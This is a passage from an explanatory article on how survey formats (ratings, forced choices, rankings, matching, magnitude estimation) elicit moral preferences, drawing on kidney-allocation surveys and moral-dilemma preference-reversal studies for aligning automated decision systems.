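# Ratings, pairwise comparisons and rankings as ways of eliciting moral preferences

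## What do ratings, comparisons, rankings and written reasons each record?

A moral preference is a person's view about which of the available actions is right when the action could seriously harm other people. Researchers collect these views on a large scale mainly so that automated systems can follow them. Most of this work concerns driverless cars that must hit someone, which the Moral Machine experiment asked the public about, and software that helps decide which patient gets a donated kidney. A later paper, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), deals with heart transplants. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) distinguish moral preferences from a shopper's. Someone judging between two patients should be impartial, whereas a shopper picks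 what is best for herself.

People can express moral preferences by scoring each option, choosing between two, ranking several or explaining their views in words. Each of these formats records some parts of a person's view and leaves out others, which researchers can recover later only by adding assumptions.

### Three rules for one kidney

People disagree in earnest about kidneys. According to *Ethics of allocation of donor organs*, a medical review, no single ethical principle for sharing out scarce medical resources commands wide acceptance, and most allocation systems mix several. Suppose, then, that a hospital has one kidney and must follow one of three rules:

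- **A:** youngest first
- **B:** sickest first
- **C:** longest wait first

Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, asked 1,267 people in Switzerland about versions of all three rules and six others. Respondents imagined 100 kidneys and 500 patients, rated the fairness of each rule from 1 to 7, and named the fairest. Here is how one invented respondent, Ana, might answer in five formats.

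| Format | Task | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Score each rule from 1 (totally unjust) to 7 (totally just) | A 3, B 6, C 6 |
| Pairwise choice | Pick the better rule in each pair | B over A, C over A, B over C |
| Ranking | Put all three in order | B, C, A |
| Best-and-worst pick | Name the best rule and the worst | Best B, worst A |
| Written reason | Explain in your own words | "Someone who could die this month goes first. But years of waiting count too, and I'd hate to choose. Age alone tells me little, unless it's a child." |

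Ben, also invented, scores A at 1, B at 3 and C at 2. He thinks all three rules are unjust. He would give the kidney to whoever would live longest with it, but that rule isn't among the three. Yet his pairwise choices, ranking and best-and-worst pick are the same as Ana's. Ben's view is plausible, since 79.7% of the general practitioners in the Swiss survey rated the rule he prefers, "prognosis", as fair for donor organs, a higher share than for any other rule.

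Among the formats without written reasons, only the **rating** distinguishes Ana from Ben, because it records absolute approval. It also allows ties, such as Ana's two sixes. The distance between two scores indicates strength of preference, but only roughly, because Ana's 6 and Ben's 6 may not stand for the same amount of approval. With only seven points available, Ana may also give the same score to two rules she could tell apart if pressed, so the rating doesn't record which she prefers.

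The rule most often rated as fair is not always the one most often chosen as fairest. Krütli and colleagues found that general practitioners most often rated prognosis as fair, but when they had to name the fairest rule for kidneys, they clearly favoured a combination of age, prognosis and drawing lots, which 72.6% had rated as fair. These results are consistent because a rule can be acceptable to most people but the favourite of few.

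A **pairwise choice** records only which of two options a person chose. Researchers usually run it as a forced choice, with no way to answer "equal", "neither" or "undecided", so Ana has to put B above C although she scored them the same. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two states that a forced answer hides: indifference, where nothing favours either option, and conflict, where strong considerations favour both. Ana is in conflict, but her choice of B looks the same in the data as that of someone who never hesitated.

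Most kidney studies ask people to choose between two patients instead of two rules, so researchers have to infer more from the answers. In one pair that Keswani and colleagues reproduce, both patients would gain 25 years of life. Patient A has waited five years, works 10 hours a week and has three elderly dependents; Patient B has waited one year, works 30 hours and has no elderly dependents. Someone who picks Patient A may be following the longest-wait rule, or may care about the dependents. To distinguish between these reasons, the researcher varies the features over many pairs and looks for patterns in the choices. Some views can't be inferred even then. As Flanigan and Si point out, a person may want harm not to fall disproportionately on one group, and what that requires for this pair of patients depends on who received all the other kidneys.

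With n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so three rules make three pairs and the nine Swiss rules would make 36. Three forced choices can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Six match a ranking, and the other two are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Comparing every pair can therefore show that a person's answers don't fit any ranking.

A **ranking** records the direction of preference for every pair in a single answer, and it can't contain circular preferences. A strict ranking doesn't allow ties, and like pairwise choice it doesn't record how strong each preference is or whether the person approves of any of the rules. There are n! possible strict rankings of n rules, which is six for three rules and 362,880 for nine. Ranking nine moral rules takes a lot of work, and a **best-and-worst pick** reduces it by asking only for the top and bottom rules. This gives the full order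 of three rules, but with nine it settles only 15 of the 36 pairs and leaves open the 21 among the seven middle rules.

Some pairwise comparisons also record ties and strength of preference. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports how the US transplant network had 431 people compare eight attributes of patients, including medical urgency, being under 18 and waiting time. For each of the 28 possible pairs, a participant could mark the two attributes as equally important, at 1, or favour one by a degree of up to 9. This format still doesn't record absolute approval, because a participant who thinks that neither attribute should matter cannot express that view.

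**Written reasons** contain information that the numbers omit. In the American exercise, one participant who called urgency and waiting time equal commented that the patient with no access to dialysis should go first, provided that the patient with the long wait could still get dialysis. Another participant also answered "equal" when comparing children with patients who need a kidney after a liver transplant, and explained, "There really isn't a comparison between these two." The answer "equal" therefore covered both a conditional preference for urgency and a refusal to compare.

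Spoken reasons add more such detail. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney decisions. Ten gave a feature weight only past some threshold or in some other nonlinear way. Six voiced uncertainty about their judgments, and four changed their opinions during the conversation. Ana's paragraph contains an order, a conflict and an exception for children, but free text has no fixed scale, so a researcher has to interpret her paragraph before comparing it with anyone else's. Many people also write nothing.

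### Matching

In a matching task, the respondent fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. This does not suit the kidney rules, because "youngest first" has no number to leave blank. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) used pairs of cancer programmes in which one saved more patients and the other relieved a painful symptom.

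In a matching task, a respondent might read that programme X saves 50 of every 100 patients but leaves them in pain, while programme Y relieves the pain. She then fills in how many patients Y would have to save for the two programmes to be equally good. If she writes 46, she would accept four more deaths per hundred patients in exchange for the relief. The researcher can infer that she should prefer Y if it saves 48 and X if it saves 44. Matching thus records the strength of a preference in a concrete unit, here lives, which no other format does directly. It doesn't record her reasons or whether she approves of either programme, since she could match two programmes that she would refuse to fund.

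Ties are possible but rare in matching, because the respondent would have to give the exact real figure without seeing it. Lemli and Landy found many more ties in ratings, and forced choice allowed none. They excluded ties when they compared the formats because, they reasoned, a tie expresses no preference. That is a sensible way to count disagreements about order, but it drops the answers of people who thought the two programmes equally ethical.

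### When equivalent questions disagree

The formats can contradict one another, which is a harder problem for researchers than differences in how much each format records. The standard assumption is that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same preference order. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, first published in 1988) named this assumption *procedure invariance* in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. They compared it to weighing two objects, where the same one comes out heavier whether they are put on a pan balance together or weighed separately on a scale.

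A *preference reversal* occurs when one format puts option A above option B and an equivalent format puts B above A. Ana's tie between B and C in the ratings, followed by her forced choice of B, is not a reversal because the ratings never put C ahead. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes a clear case involving two highway safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives than programme Y, at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% took X. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. X cost $55 million, so anyone who wrote a lower figure for it implied that X was too expensive and Y was preferable. Only 4% of the answers from these groups favoured X.

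Different people did the two tasks, so those figures show that the majority flipped but not how many individuals contradicted themselves. Experiments with gambles have measured this. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, each player chose between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, then set a minimum selling price for each bet. Of those who chose the likely win, 87% put a higher price on the other bet.

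Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, instead of recalling one they already hold. The rival view is that the preference already exists and the formats measure it badly. In support of this view, two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Moral surveys normally have none of these features, so the results are of little help to people who run them.

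Formats also differ in whether respondents see the options together. In *joint evaluation* people judge two or more options side by side, and in *separate evaluation* they judge one alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) treats these as the ends of a continuum, because a person who sees options one after another can still remember the earlier ones. It describes a study of salary offers to two job candidates. One had written 70 programs in the relevant computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. When participants saw both candidates, they offered the more experienced one a higher salary, $33,200 against $31,200. When each participant saw only one candidate, the more experienced one got the lower offer, $26,800 against $32,700. According to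 the paper, a grade is meaningful by itself, but 70 programs is hard to judge without another candidate's number for comparison.

Choices and rankings are always joint. Ratings are joint if Ana sees the three rules on one page and separate if she sees only one. A study that compares separate ratings with choices therefore changes both the response format and whether the options are seen together. Lemli and Landy suspect that this accounts for many of the reported reversals between rating and choice. In *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), Sunstein argues that neither mode is reliable, since a side-by-side contrast can inflate a difference that hardly matters, and that the better mode depends on the purpose.

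### An average ranking or a spread of views

To combine answers from many people, researchers usually assume a *latent utility*, an unobserved number u(x) for how good a person finds option x. In the version that Keswani and colleagues set out, the person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y). A respondent need not be a utilitarian to have a latent utility; one who marks patients down for past misconduct has one too. Under this definition, choices don't record how strongly someone prefers an option, because utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for the three rules produce the same choices as utilities of 1, 2 and 300. Random-utility models infer strength by adding noise to each answer, assuming that people waver more when two options are close.

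The researcher's next step depends on whether she wants an average ranking or the *preference distribution*. An average ranking is a single order or set of scores that represents the whole group. The preference distribution is the share of the population that holds each pattern of preference.

Two towns of 600 people can have identical pairwise votes but different rankings. In one, 300 people rank the kidney rules A, B, C and 300 rank them C, B, A. In the other, 100 people hold each of the six possible rankings. Every pairwise vote in both towns is a 300 to 300 tie, so a survey that gives each person one pair cannot distinguish them. Yet in the divided town sickest-first (B) is nobody's last choice and would make a tolerable compromise, while in the mixed town 200 people put it last. Collecting a full ranking from each person would reveal this difference, but ratings would be needed to show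 whether those 200 merely like the rule least or, like Ben with all three, think it unjust.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues pooled all respondents' pairwise choices into one set of scores for types of patient and built the scores into a matching algorithm as a proof of concept. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that using a single set of scores assumes that people hold broadly similar views, when the survey answers varied greatly.

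An average also depends on who answered. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65% of the participants in the American exercise and patients 10%, so the overall weights leaned towards the professionals' views. Larkin warns that the exercise is not a public opinion survey. In Switzerland, 69.5% of lay people rated it fair to give donor organs first to those who had waited longest, while general practitioners were divided, so a pooled score for that rule would not describe either group.

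## Do choosing, rating and matching put two acts in the same moral order?

Choosing and rating usually give the same order when people see both acts side by side. Matching often gives a different order, even when the same person does both tasks.

Researchers test this with pairs of acts in which each act is better on one attribute. In one pair, a person either kills someone directly and violently to save 100 others, or kills someone indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save 5. The direct killing saves more people, but the manner of killing is better in the indirect one, so people can reasonably order them either way.

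Here too, a matching answer implies a choice. Suppose that in the choice version the indirect act saves 5 people and the direct act saves 100. A respondent who writes that the direct act would have to save 40 people to be as right as the indirect act counts as favouring the direct act, because it saves more than 40. A respondent who writes 300 counts as favouring the indirect act. If respondents instead fill in the number for the indirect act, any answer above 5 counts as favouring the direct act. The inference assumes only that saving more lives makes an act better when nothing else changes.

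### Matching favours the option that saves more lives

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) compared the three formats on pairs of killings like this one. The percentages below come from the team's conference poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*. The article reports the same three comparisons, with differences in the same direction. Lemli and Landy applied the method to their cancer programmes, using nine pairs with symptoms such as chest pain or mouth sores.

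The table shows the average share of pairs in which respondents favoured the option that saved more lives. The cancer figures leave out ties.

| Options and design | People | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killings, different people in each format | 97 | 60% | – | 92% |
| Killings, different people in each format | 93 | – | 53% | 93% |
| Killings, same people about two weeks apart | 134 | 54% | 52% | 86% |
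| Cancer programmes, different people in each format | 149 | 57% | 62% | 85% |
| Cancer programmes, same people about two weeks apart | 138 | 46% | 42% | 59% |

In the killing experiments, the direct act ranks first in every format, so comparing only the overall winners shows no reversal. But people appear split when they choose between the acts and nearly unanimous when they answer by matching.

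Individuals did reverse their preferences in the experiment that tested the same people twice, where everyone did the matching task and either chose or rated. People favoured the direct act in 53% of pairs when choosing or rating and in 86% when matching, so they must have switched sides on at least roughly a third of the pairs. With the cancer programmes, even the overall preference changed, as people favoured the more effective programme in 44% of the choices and ratings but 59% of the matching answers.

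Lemli and Landy also counted reversals in each direction. Depending on the symptom, 24% to 33% of respondents favoured the more effective programme in matching and the gentler one in the other format, while 13% to 22% did the opposite. On average, about 45% of respondents reversed their preference on a given pair. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency, which would also appear if people answered the same question twice. The change of format better explains why the first kind of reversal was more common than the second, by about 12 percentage points.

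Lemli and Landy deliberately used close cases. They ran two pretests to find symptoms bad enough, and survival rates far enough apart, that people might plausibly favour either programme. Their results show how much the format can change a judgment when the considerations are nearly balanced. A programme that saved 90% of patients would presumably be preferred to one that saved 10% in any format.

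Lemli and Landy excluded 102 of the 251 people who finished the first cancer experiment because they incorrectly answered a warm-up question in which one programme both saved more patients and removed the symptom. The group sizes imply that the matching group lost the most people. At least 100 participants should have received the matching task, but only about 45 remain in the analysis, whereas about 70% of those who chose or rated remain. The people left in the matching group may be unusually comfortable with numbers, which could itself lead them to favour the programme with the better survival rate. The later experiment with students largely avoids this problem, since the analysis kept 138 of the 144 who finished both sessions. The gap between matching and the other formats was 15 points in that experiment, compared with 25 in the first. The smaller gap is the safer estimate, although students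 also differ from online workers in other ways.

The two experiments that tested people twice are not fully independent, because the students judged the killings and the cancer programmes in the same laboratory sessions. Even with much the same people and the same formats, the gap was 33 points for killings and 15 for cancer programmes, so no single correction could convert matching answers into choices across moral topics.

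Students who did better on a short test of analytic thinking reversed less often on the cancer programmes (a correlation of −0.25), and those who said they trusted their intuition reversed slightly more often (0.18). For the killings, Landy and colleagues found a similar link with trust in intuition (0.24) but none with analytic thinking. These correlations are too weak to predict who will reverse.

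The wording "more morally right" doesn't seem to explain the reversal either. In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues asked 115 people about the same killings, but asked which act they more strongly believed to be forbidden, permissible or required. Answers again reversed between matching and the other two formats. The team regards matching as the more reflective task and concludes that reflection makes people more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with the total number of lives saved.

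### Does matching draw attention to lives or to numbers?

That conclusion is open to doubt because all of these experiments gave the number of lives as a figure but described the manner of killing or the symptom in words. Matching might lead people to think harder about saving lives, or it might lead them to focus on whichever attribute has a number.

Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026), in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?*, separated these possibilities by asking how severely to punish negligent people. Each pair compared a more careless person who did less damage with a less careless person who did more. In one experiment, they described carelessness with a number. One driver might have drunk more beers but hit only a parked car, while another had drunk fewer and hit a pedestrian. In the other experiment, they described damage with a number, so that an "extremely drunk" driver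 killed 2 people and one who was "a little buzzed" killed 8. According to the conference poster, *Noticing Numbers or Noticing Negligence?*, 206 people took part in the first experiment and 91 in the second.

Matching answers tended to follow whichever attribute was expressed as a number. Choices tended to follow the outcome, so people chose to punish the driver who did more damage, while ratings depended more on how negligent the driver had been. If matching simply made people reflect on consequences, it should have favoured outcomes in both experiments. A better explanation of the killing results is therefore that lives saved got more weight in matching partly because they were the numerical attribute.

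The result for ratings is less certain. On the poster, the team concluded that ratings followed whichever attribute was described in words, but in the article it linked them to negligence and described the overall support for its hypotheses as mixed. Still, choosing and rating gave different results even though participants saw the scenarios in pairs.

Suppose researchers running a kidney survey ask how many extra years of waiting would make up for a patient being less sick. If they give waiting time as a number but describe sickness in words, the finding about matching implies that the answers may overstate how much people care about waiting.

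### Choosing between programmes already matched as equal

Another design asks people to choose between two options they have already said are equally good. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2023, first published in 2020) first asked people to match medical projects that helped different groups. A participant might say that a project would have to treat 150 future patients to be as attractive as one that treated 100 existing patients. Later she had to choose between those two projects. The instructions encouraged anyone who still found them equal to choose at random, for instance by flipping a coin.

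The team ran this first in Sweden, where 150 people made usable choices at least a month after matching, and then in the United States, where 435 people chose immediately after matching. If people had no preference between the projects at their own matching point, each project should have received about half of the choices. In the American study, 88% chose children over adults and 86% chose existing over future patients. Among those who had valued existing patients more highly when matching, 82% chose to save fewer existing patients rather than the larger number of future patients they themselves had set as equivalent.

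Gender gave the most striking result. In the matching task, 95% of the Americans said that saving 100 women was as good as saving 100 men. When they had to choose, 82% of those same people saved the women. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people mainly want an answer they can justify to others. Equal treatment is the easiest answer to defend, but people can't give it when they are forced to choose.

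This pattern did not hold for every attribute. In Sweden, 79% chose to treat patients who would certainly die without help over patients who already had a 30% chance of survival, but only 46% did so in the United States. As a check, both studies also offered a choice between two identical projects. In Sweden, 61% chose the one always listed first. The American study varied the order, and the split was close to even (47% to 53%), so people can choose evenly when nothing distinguishes the options.

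*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) used the same design to set safety against money. Participants read about two treatments for a cancer that would otherwise kill the patients within a year. One treatment killed 1% of patients and the other killed nobody. Participants filled in a cost for the safer treatment that made the two equally attractive, and later chose between them at that cost. A second scenario used a 2% risk of paralysis. Across both scenarios, members of the Swedish public chose the safer treatment 92% of the time. Specialists in setting health-care priorities chose it only slightly less often, 84% of the time.

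The 92% covers only the Swedish participants who gave a usable cost in the cancer scenario, 660 of 1,217. The others priced the safer treatment no higher than the riskier one, and Persson and colleagues think that most of them were protesting against putting a price on health.

Lemli and Landy point out that these choices might only be *tie-breaking* rather than hidden preferences. Like Ana with her two equally rated rules, someone who sincerely values men and women equally can pick women every time without contradicting her earlier answer. Respondents were invited to flip a coin, but a person who is indifferent doesn't have to choose randomly. A designer of automated decision systems who saw only the forced choices might conclude that 82% of the public think women's lives are worth more, and might then build a system that sacrificed several men to save one woman. Nearly all of the respondents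 had rejected that exchange rate when they could state one.

However, tie-breaking cannot explain the experiments with fixed pairs, where the researcher sets both numbers. A respondent who writes 40 when the direct act saves 100 has implied a definite preference for the direct act, so she contradicts herself if she then chooses the indirect one. Those experiments are therefore better evidence of reversal, while the choices between matched programmes are better evidence of which considerations people turn to when the numbers favour neither programme. The matched choices don't show how strong those considerations are, since nobody in Persson's study had to say how much more the safe treatment could cost before they gave it up.

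### Why the order might change

The best-known explanation is the *prominence hypothesis* of Tversky and colleagues, which holds that the more important attribute counts for more when people choose than when they match. In their highway example, the prominent attribute was saving lives and the other was cost. People choosing between programmes can pick the one that saves more lives, which is easy to justify. When they match programmes by filling in a missing cost, they have to work out how much money the additional lives saved are worth.

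Their *contingent-weighting model* expresses this idea mathematically. In a simple additive version, the value of act x in task t is

V_t(x) = a_t × M(x) + b_t × L(x)

Here M(x) is a score for the manner of killing and L(x) is a score for the lives saved. These scores are the same in every task, but the weights a_t and b_t depend on whether the person is choosing or matching. If the manner of killing is the prominent attribute, a_t is larger relative to b_t in choice than in matching.

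Suppose that the direct act scores 0 on manner and the indirect act scores 10. Every ten lives saved earn one point, so the direct act scores 10 on lives and the indirect act scores 0.5. If we invent weights for manner and lives that add up to 1, a modest change in those weights is enough to reverse the order of the two acts.

| Task | Weight on manner | Weight on lives | Value of direct act | Value of indirect act | Lives the direct act must save to be equal |
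|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 155 |
| Matching | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 | about 72 |

When this person chooses, she rejects the direct act because her weights require it to save 155 lives and it saves only 100. When she matches, she writes 72, which implies that 100 lives are more than enough. The order flips once the weight on lives passes about 0.51. Someone whose weight on lives was 0.9 in choice, with 0.1 on the other attribute, would favour the direct act in both tasks even if her weights shifted a little. A small shift in weights therefore reverses the order only in close cases.

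The model describes a reversal well, but it needs independent evidence about which attribute is prominent. Otherwise a researcher can call an attribute prominent because people based their choices on it, and then use its prominence to explain those choices. Persson and colleagues could argue in advance that patients' health would outrank money. Lemli and Landy concede that the cancer programmes are a harder case, since there are good reasons to consider either survival or suffering the more important attribute.

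*Strategy compatibility* is a rival explanation that doesn't depend on this ranking. On this view, tasks that require a qualitative answer, such as a choice, encourage simple qualitative reasoning, while tasks that require a quantity encourage people to calculate trade-offs. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* supports this explanation with experiments on options that differed in attributes such as price and quality. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often in choice than in matching, and ratings fell in between. In the moral experiments, ratings were much closer to choices, so this intermediate position may not hold for killings and cancer programmes.

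*Scale compatibility* is the related idea that an attribute gains weight when it is measured in the same units as the answer. A respondent who answers with a number of beers may give more weight to beers. The idea fits the punishment experiments well.

Weights might not change if matching answers are simply biased. Erlandsson and colleagues raise the possibility of *anchoring*, in which people start from the number printed beside the blank and don't move far enough from it. Suppose a woman thinks that saving 100 children is as good as saving 200 adults. She starts from the printed 100, moves up and stops at 130 as her matching answer. She later chooses to save 100 children over 130 adults, as her real view requires, so the mistake was in her matching answer and not in her choice.

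Anchoring could also produce the results for fixed pairs. A respondent who sees 5 lives beside the blank and writes 30 counts as favouring the direct act, because 30 is less than 100. A respondent who sees 100 beside the blank and writes 60 also counts as favouring it, because 60 is more than 5. Staying close to the printed number therefore favours the option with more lives, wherever the blank is. The same would happen with beers or deaths, so the punishment experiments don't rule out anchoring.

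Persson and colleagues doubt that biased matching explains their results. They cite earlier work by Slovic that found the pattern without such a bias, and note that their specialists had experience both valuing treatments and choosing between them. Matching answers seem to contain some real information. In both of Erlandsson's studies, people who had asked for more compensation before giving up the favoured group were somewhat less likely to choose that group later. But a consistent bias in the answers can still put two acts in the wrong order. An experiment that varied the printed number would show how large the bias is.

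### Does matching ask a different question?

Some researchers reply that reversals are not contradictions, because matching measures what a person thinks something is worth, while choice measures which option the person wants. A shopper can think one painting is worth more money and still prefer to hang another on her wall.

Lemli and Landy argue that this defence fails for ethics. Lives have no market price that could differ from the respondent's own view, and in each task she judges which of two options is ethically better. If she says that a direct killing must save 72 people to be as right as the alternative, it's hard to see how she could consistently deny that a killing that saves 100 is better than the alternative.

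Their argument works for someone who accepts that enough lives could make the two acts equal. It is weaker for someone who thinks direct killing is wrong however many people it saves. When the blank is for the direct act, no number expresses her view. When the blank is for the indirect act, she counts as favouring it only if she writes a number from 0 to 4, which would be a strange answer to a question about saving lives. Erlandsson's American study dealt with this problem by letting participants enter zero when they thought no number could make the projects equal.

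Another experiment on Landy's poster shows the same weakness more clearly. Some participants said whether it would be right to kill one person directly to save 50, and on average they agreed in 4.0 of 6 scenarios. Others stated how many lives would have to be saved to make the killing right, and their answers implied agreement in 5.6 of 6. The second question presupposes that some number is high enough. People who reject that assumption may have given a number just to answer the question. For them, the two questions are different, and the matching answer misrepresents their view.

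### How closely choosing and rating agree

The samples are small, which is a bigger problem for some conclusions than for others. Chance is unlikely to explain two of the gaps. The 32-point gap between choice and matching for killings, from 97 people, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 42 points, and the gap between rating and matching, from 93 people, has one of about 29 to 51. The more serious limitation is that one group of researchers ran all the experiments that directly compare the three formats, mostly with American online workers and students at one university.

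Small samples limit the claim that choosing and rating agree. In the first cancer experiment, ratings favoured the more effective programme 5 points more often than choices did, and in the second they favoured it 4 points less often. Neither difference was statistically significant. Lemli and Landy calculate that they would need 1,230 people to reliably detect a difference as small as the first, whereas their tests could only rule out differences of more than about 17 points. The two formats may therefore differ by enough to matter in a close public vote.

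With that qualification, people who see two acts together usually put them in the same order whether they choose one or score both. The punishment experiments are the main exception. In most moral surveys that show options side by side, researchers can probably use ratings without changing the order much, and they will also learn which respondents consider the options equal.

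## What does a moral rating measure when each person sets the scale?

A moral rating measures how an act compares with other acts the respondent has in mind. Someone who rates an act from 1, "not at all wrong", to 7, "extremely wrong", has to decide what would deserve a 7. Survey designers rarely tell her, so she bases her decision on the cases in front of her. People who see two acts side by side can score both on the same scale, but if different people rate each act, the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

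A simple formula shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose people place an act between the mildest and the worst acts that come to mind:

rating = 1 + 6 × (s − L) / (H − L)

Here s is how severe the person thinks the act is, and L and H are the severities of the mildest and worst acts she has in mind. Suppose a cruel prank has a severity of 30 and a war crime 800. Someone who reads only about the prank thinks of other pranks, which range from 0 to 36, and rates it 6.0. Someone who reads only about the war crime thinks of atrocities, which range from 0 to 1,000, and rates it 5.8. The prank gets the higher rating although neither person thinks it is worse. A person who saw both acts and used the wider range would rate the prank 1.2.

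Experiments with plain numbers test this idea well, because everyone knows which number is larger. In 1999, Birnbaum asked people to rate the size of a number from 1 to 10. People who saw only 9 gave it higher ratings than a separate group gave 221. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, got the same result with the original scale (6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221), but more than half of the people who saw 9 had answered "9". When people used a slider without numbers, they rated 221 larger. Birnbaum's result therefore came mainly from people confusing the number with the scale.

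On the slider, people still rated 9 above 009 and −2 above 2. The zeros in 009 suggest comparing it with three-digit numbers, and the minus sign in −2 suggests comparing it with negative numbers. A case can thus influence what people compare it with, though here the effect was too weak to make people rate 9 above 221.

### A cruel prank and a war crime

*How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports a moral version of this mistake. In nine experiments, ratings could make a humiliating prank look as immoral as an internationally recognised war crime involving murder, or more so. Chituc (2025), a cognitive scientist who announced the paper online, explained that people rated the war crime as worse only when they judged both acts. He compared the ratings to everyday adjectives, since someone who says they have a small house and a big dog doesn't mean that the dog is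 larger than the house.

The result disappeared when the researchers used *magnitude estimation*, in which people judge each case against a stated benchmark. S. S. Stevens developed the method in the 1950s to measure how strong a stimulus seems. In the common version that Hanover College describes in a teaching exercise, the experimenter gives a standard stimulus a value such as 20, and participants judge other stimuli against it. A moral survey with the theft of a bicycle as its benchmark could work like this:

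1. The researcher describes the theft and sets its wrongness at 20.
2. The respondent reads about another act and gives it a number in proportion. An act twice as wrong as the theft gets 40, and one half as wrong gets 10. There is no highest number.
3. The researcher divides each answer by 20 to find how many times as wrong as the theft the respondent considers the act.
4. The researcher combines the answers, often with a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very large numbers.

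Suppose three people give a war crime 200, 400 and 6,400. They consider it 10, 20 and 320 times as wrong as the theft. The ordinary average of these ratios is about 117, which mostly reflects one person's answer. The geometric mean is the cube root of 10 × 20 × 320, which is 40.

With a benchmark, people put the war crime above the prank whether they judged the two acts together or separately. Researchers would notice if ratings put a prank above a murder, but they could easily mistake a wrong order between two similar acts for a discovery. That makes the paper's second case study more troubling. It concerns *moral luck*, the influence of chance outcomes on moral judgment, as when two drivers are equally careless but only one hits a pedestrian. Using magnitude estimation instead of ratings led to essentially the opposite conclusion from a recent study's.

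One weakness of magnitude estimation is that people can disagree about the benchmark they compare acts with. If the benchmark is stealing a bicycle, which Ana thinks is trivial and Ben thinks is serious, Ana will give a war crime a higher number than Ben does even if they condemn it equally. The method also doesn't measure absolute approval. If Ben finds "youngest first" twice as unfair as drawing lots, we still don't know whether he could accept either rule.

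The method also assumes that people can judge how many times worse one act is than another. *Moral severity is represented as a domain general magnitude* partly supports this assumption. Participants saw every pair from a set of 20 violations and chose the more severe one, and their response times suggested that they compare severity much as they compare other magnitudes. The support is only partial because a person can be sure that murder is worse than lying without knowing whether it is 50 or 5,000 times worse.

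Comparisons between groups of people have the same problem. Chituc gives the example of "supertasters", who experience every taste more intensely than other people. "Very strong" therefore means something stronger to them, and an ordinary 10-point scale hides the difference. The scale can also create differences. Chituc's team twice found a sex difference in anger with a 10-point scale, but not with a scale that taste researchers had developed to deal with this problem. If doctors rate a kidney rule lower than patients do, they may dislike it more, or "very unfair" may mean something milder to them.

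### Do people change their minds when they see both acts?

Landy and colleagues used ratings throughout to isolate the effect of seeing two acts together. They divided 305 online workers into three groups. One rated only direct killings that saved 100 people, another rated only indirect killings that saved 5, and the third rated both on the same page. Higher ratings mean people considered the act more right.

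| How people saw the acts | Direct killing, saves 100 | Indirect killing, saves 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Apart | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Together | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The order reversed, and the change in the gap is statistically significant (p = 0.010). But the new gap of 0.09 is practically a tie when individual ratings have a standard deviation of nearly 3. Seeing both acts removed a clear preference for the indirect killing without creating a clear preference for the direct one. The rating of the indirect killing fell by 0.82, while that of the direct killing rose by only 0.46.

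Hsee and colleagues explain such reversals, like the one between their two job candidates, by *evaluability*, how easily a person can judge an attribute without a comparison. Seeing a second option makes a difficult attribute easier to judge, so people give it more weight. The order can reverse when one option is better on the easy attribute and the other on the difficult one.

The weight people give to fairness can depend on whether they see options separately or together. Suppose one job pays $75,000 to the candidate and to everyone with similar credentials, while another pays the candidate $85,000 but similar people $95,000. People tend to prefer the equal offer when they assess the jobs one at a time and the better-paid one when they see both. Unequal pay is obvious in a single offer, but $75,000 looks low mainly beside $85,000. Likewise, a violent killing appalls readers without any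 comparison, but saving 5 people seems a smaller achievement next to saving 100.

If evaluability explains the gap, the second act changes what people think, whereas a shifting scale changes only the number they give to the same opinion. A benchmark could help separate the two explanations. It should remove a gap caused by shifting scales, as it did for the prank, but a gap caused by evaluability could survive, because a theft as benchmark doesn't help anyone judge whether saving 5 people is a lot. Landy's experiment had no benchmark, so either explanation could account for its result.

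Choices provide another test because they have no rating scale to shift. Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, asked 300 people what they would do about a runaway boxcar. One group could flip a switch to divert the boxcar away from three workers and onto a side track, where it would kill one. A second group could flip a switch to drop a man through a trap door into the boxcar's path, killing him and saving five. A third group faced both situations at once and had time to flip only one switch.

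Among people who saw only one situation, 75.5% would divert the boxcar and 41% would drop the man. Among those who saw both, 45% would drop the man, 18.1% would divert the boxcar and 37.2% would do neither.

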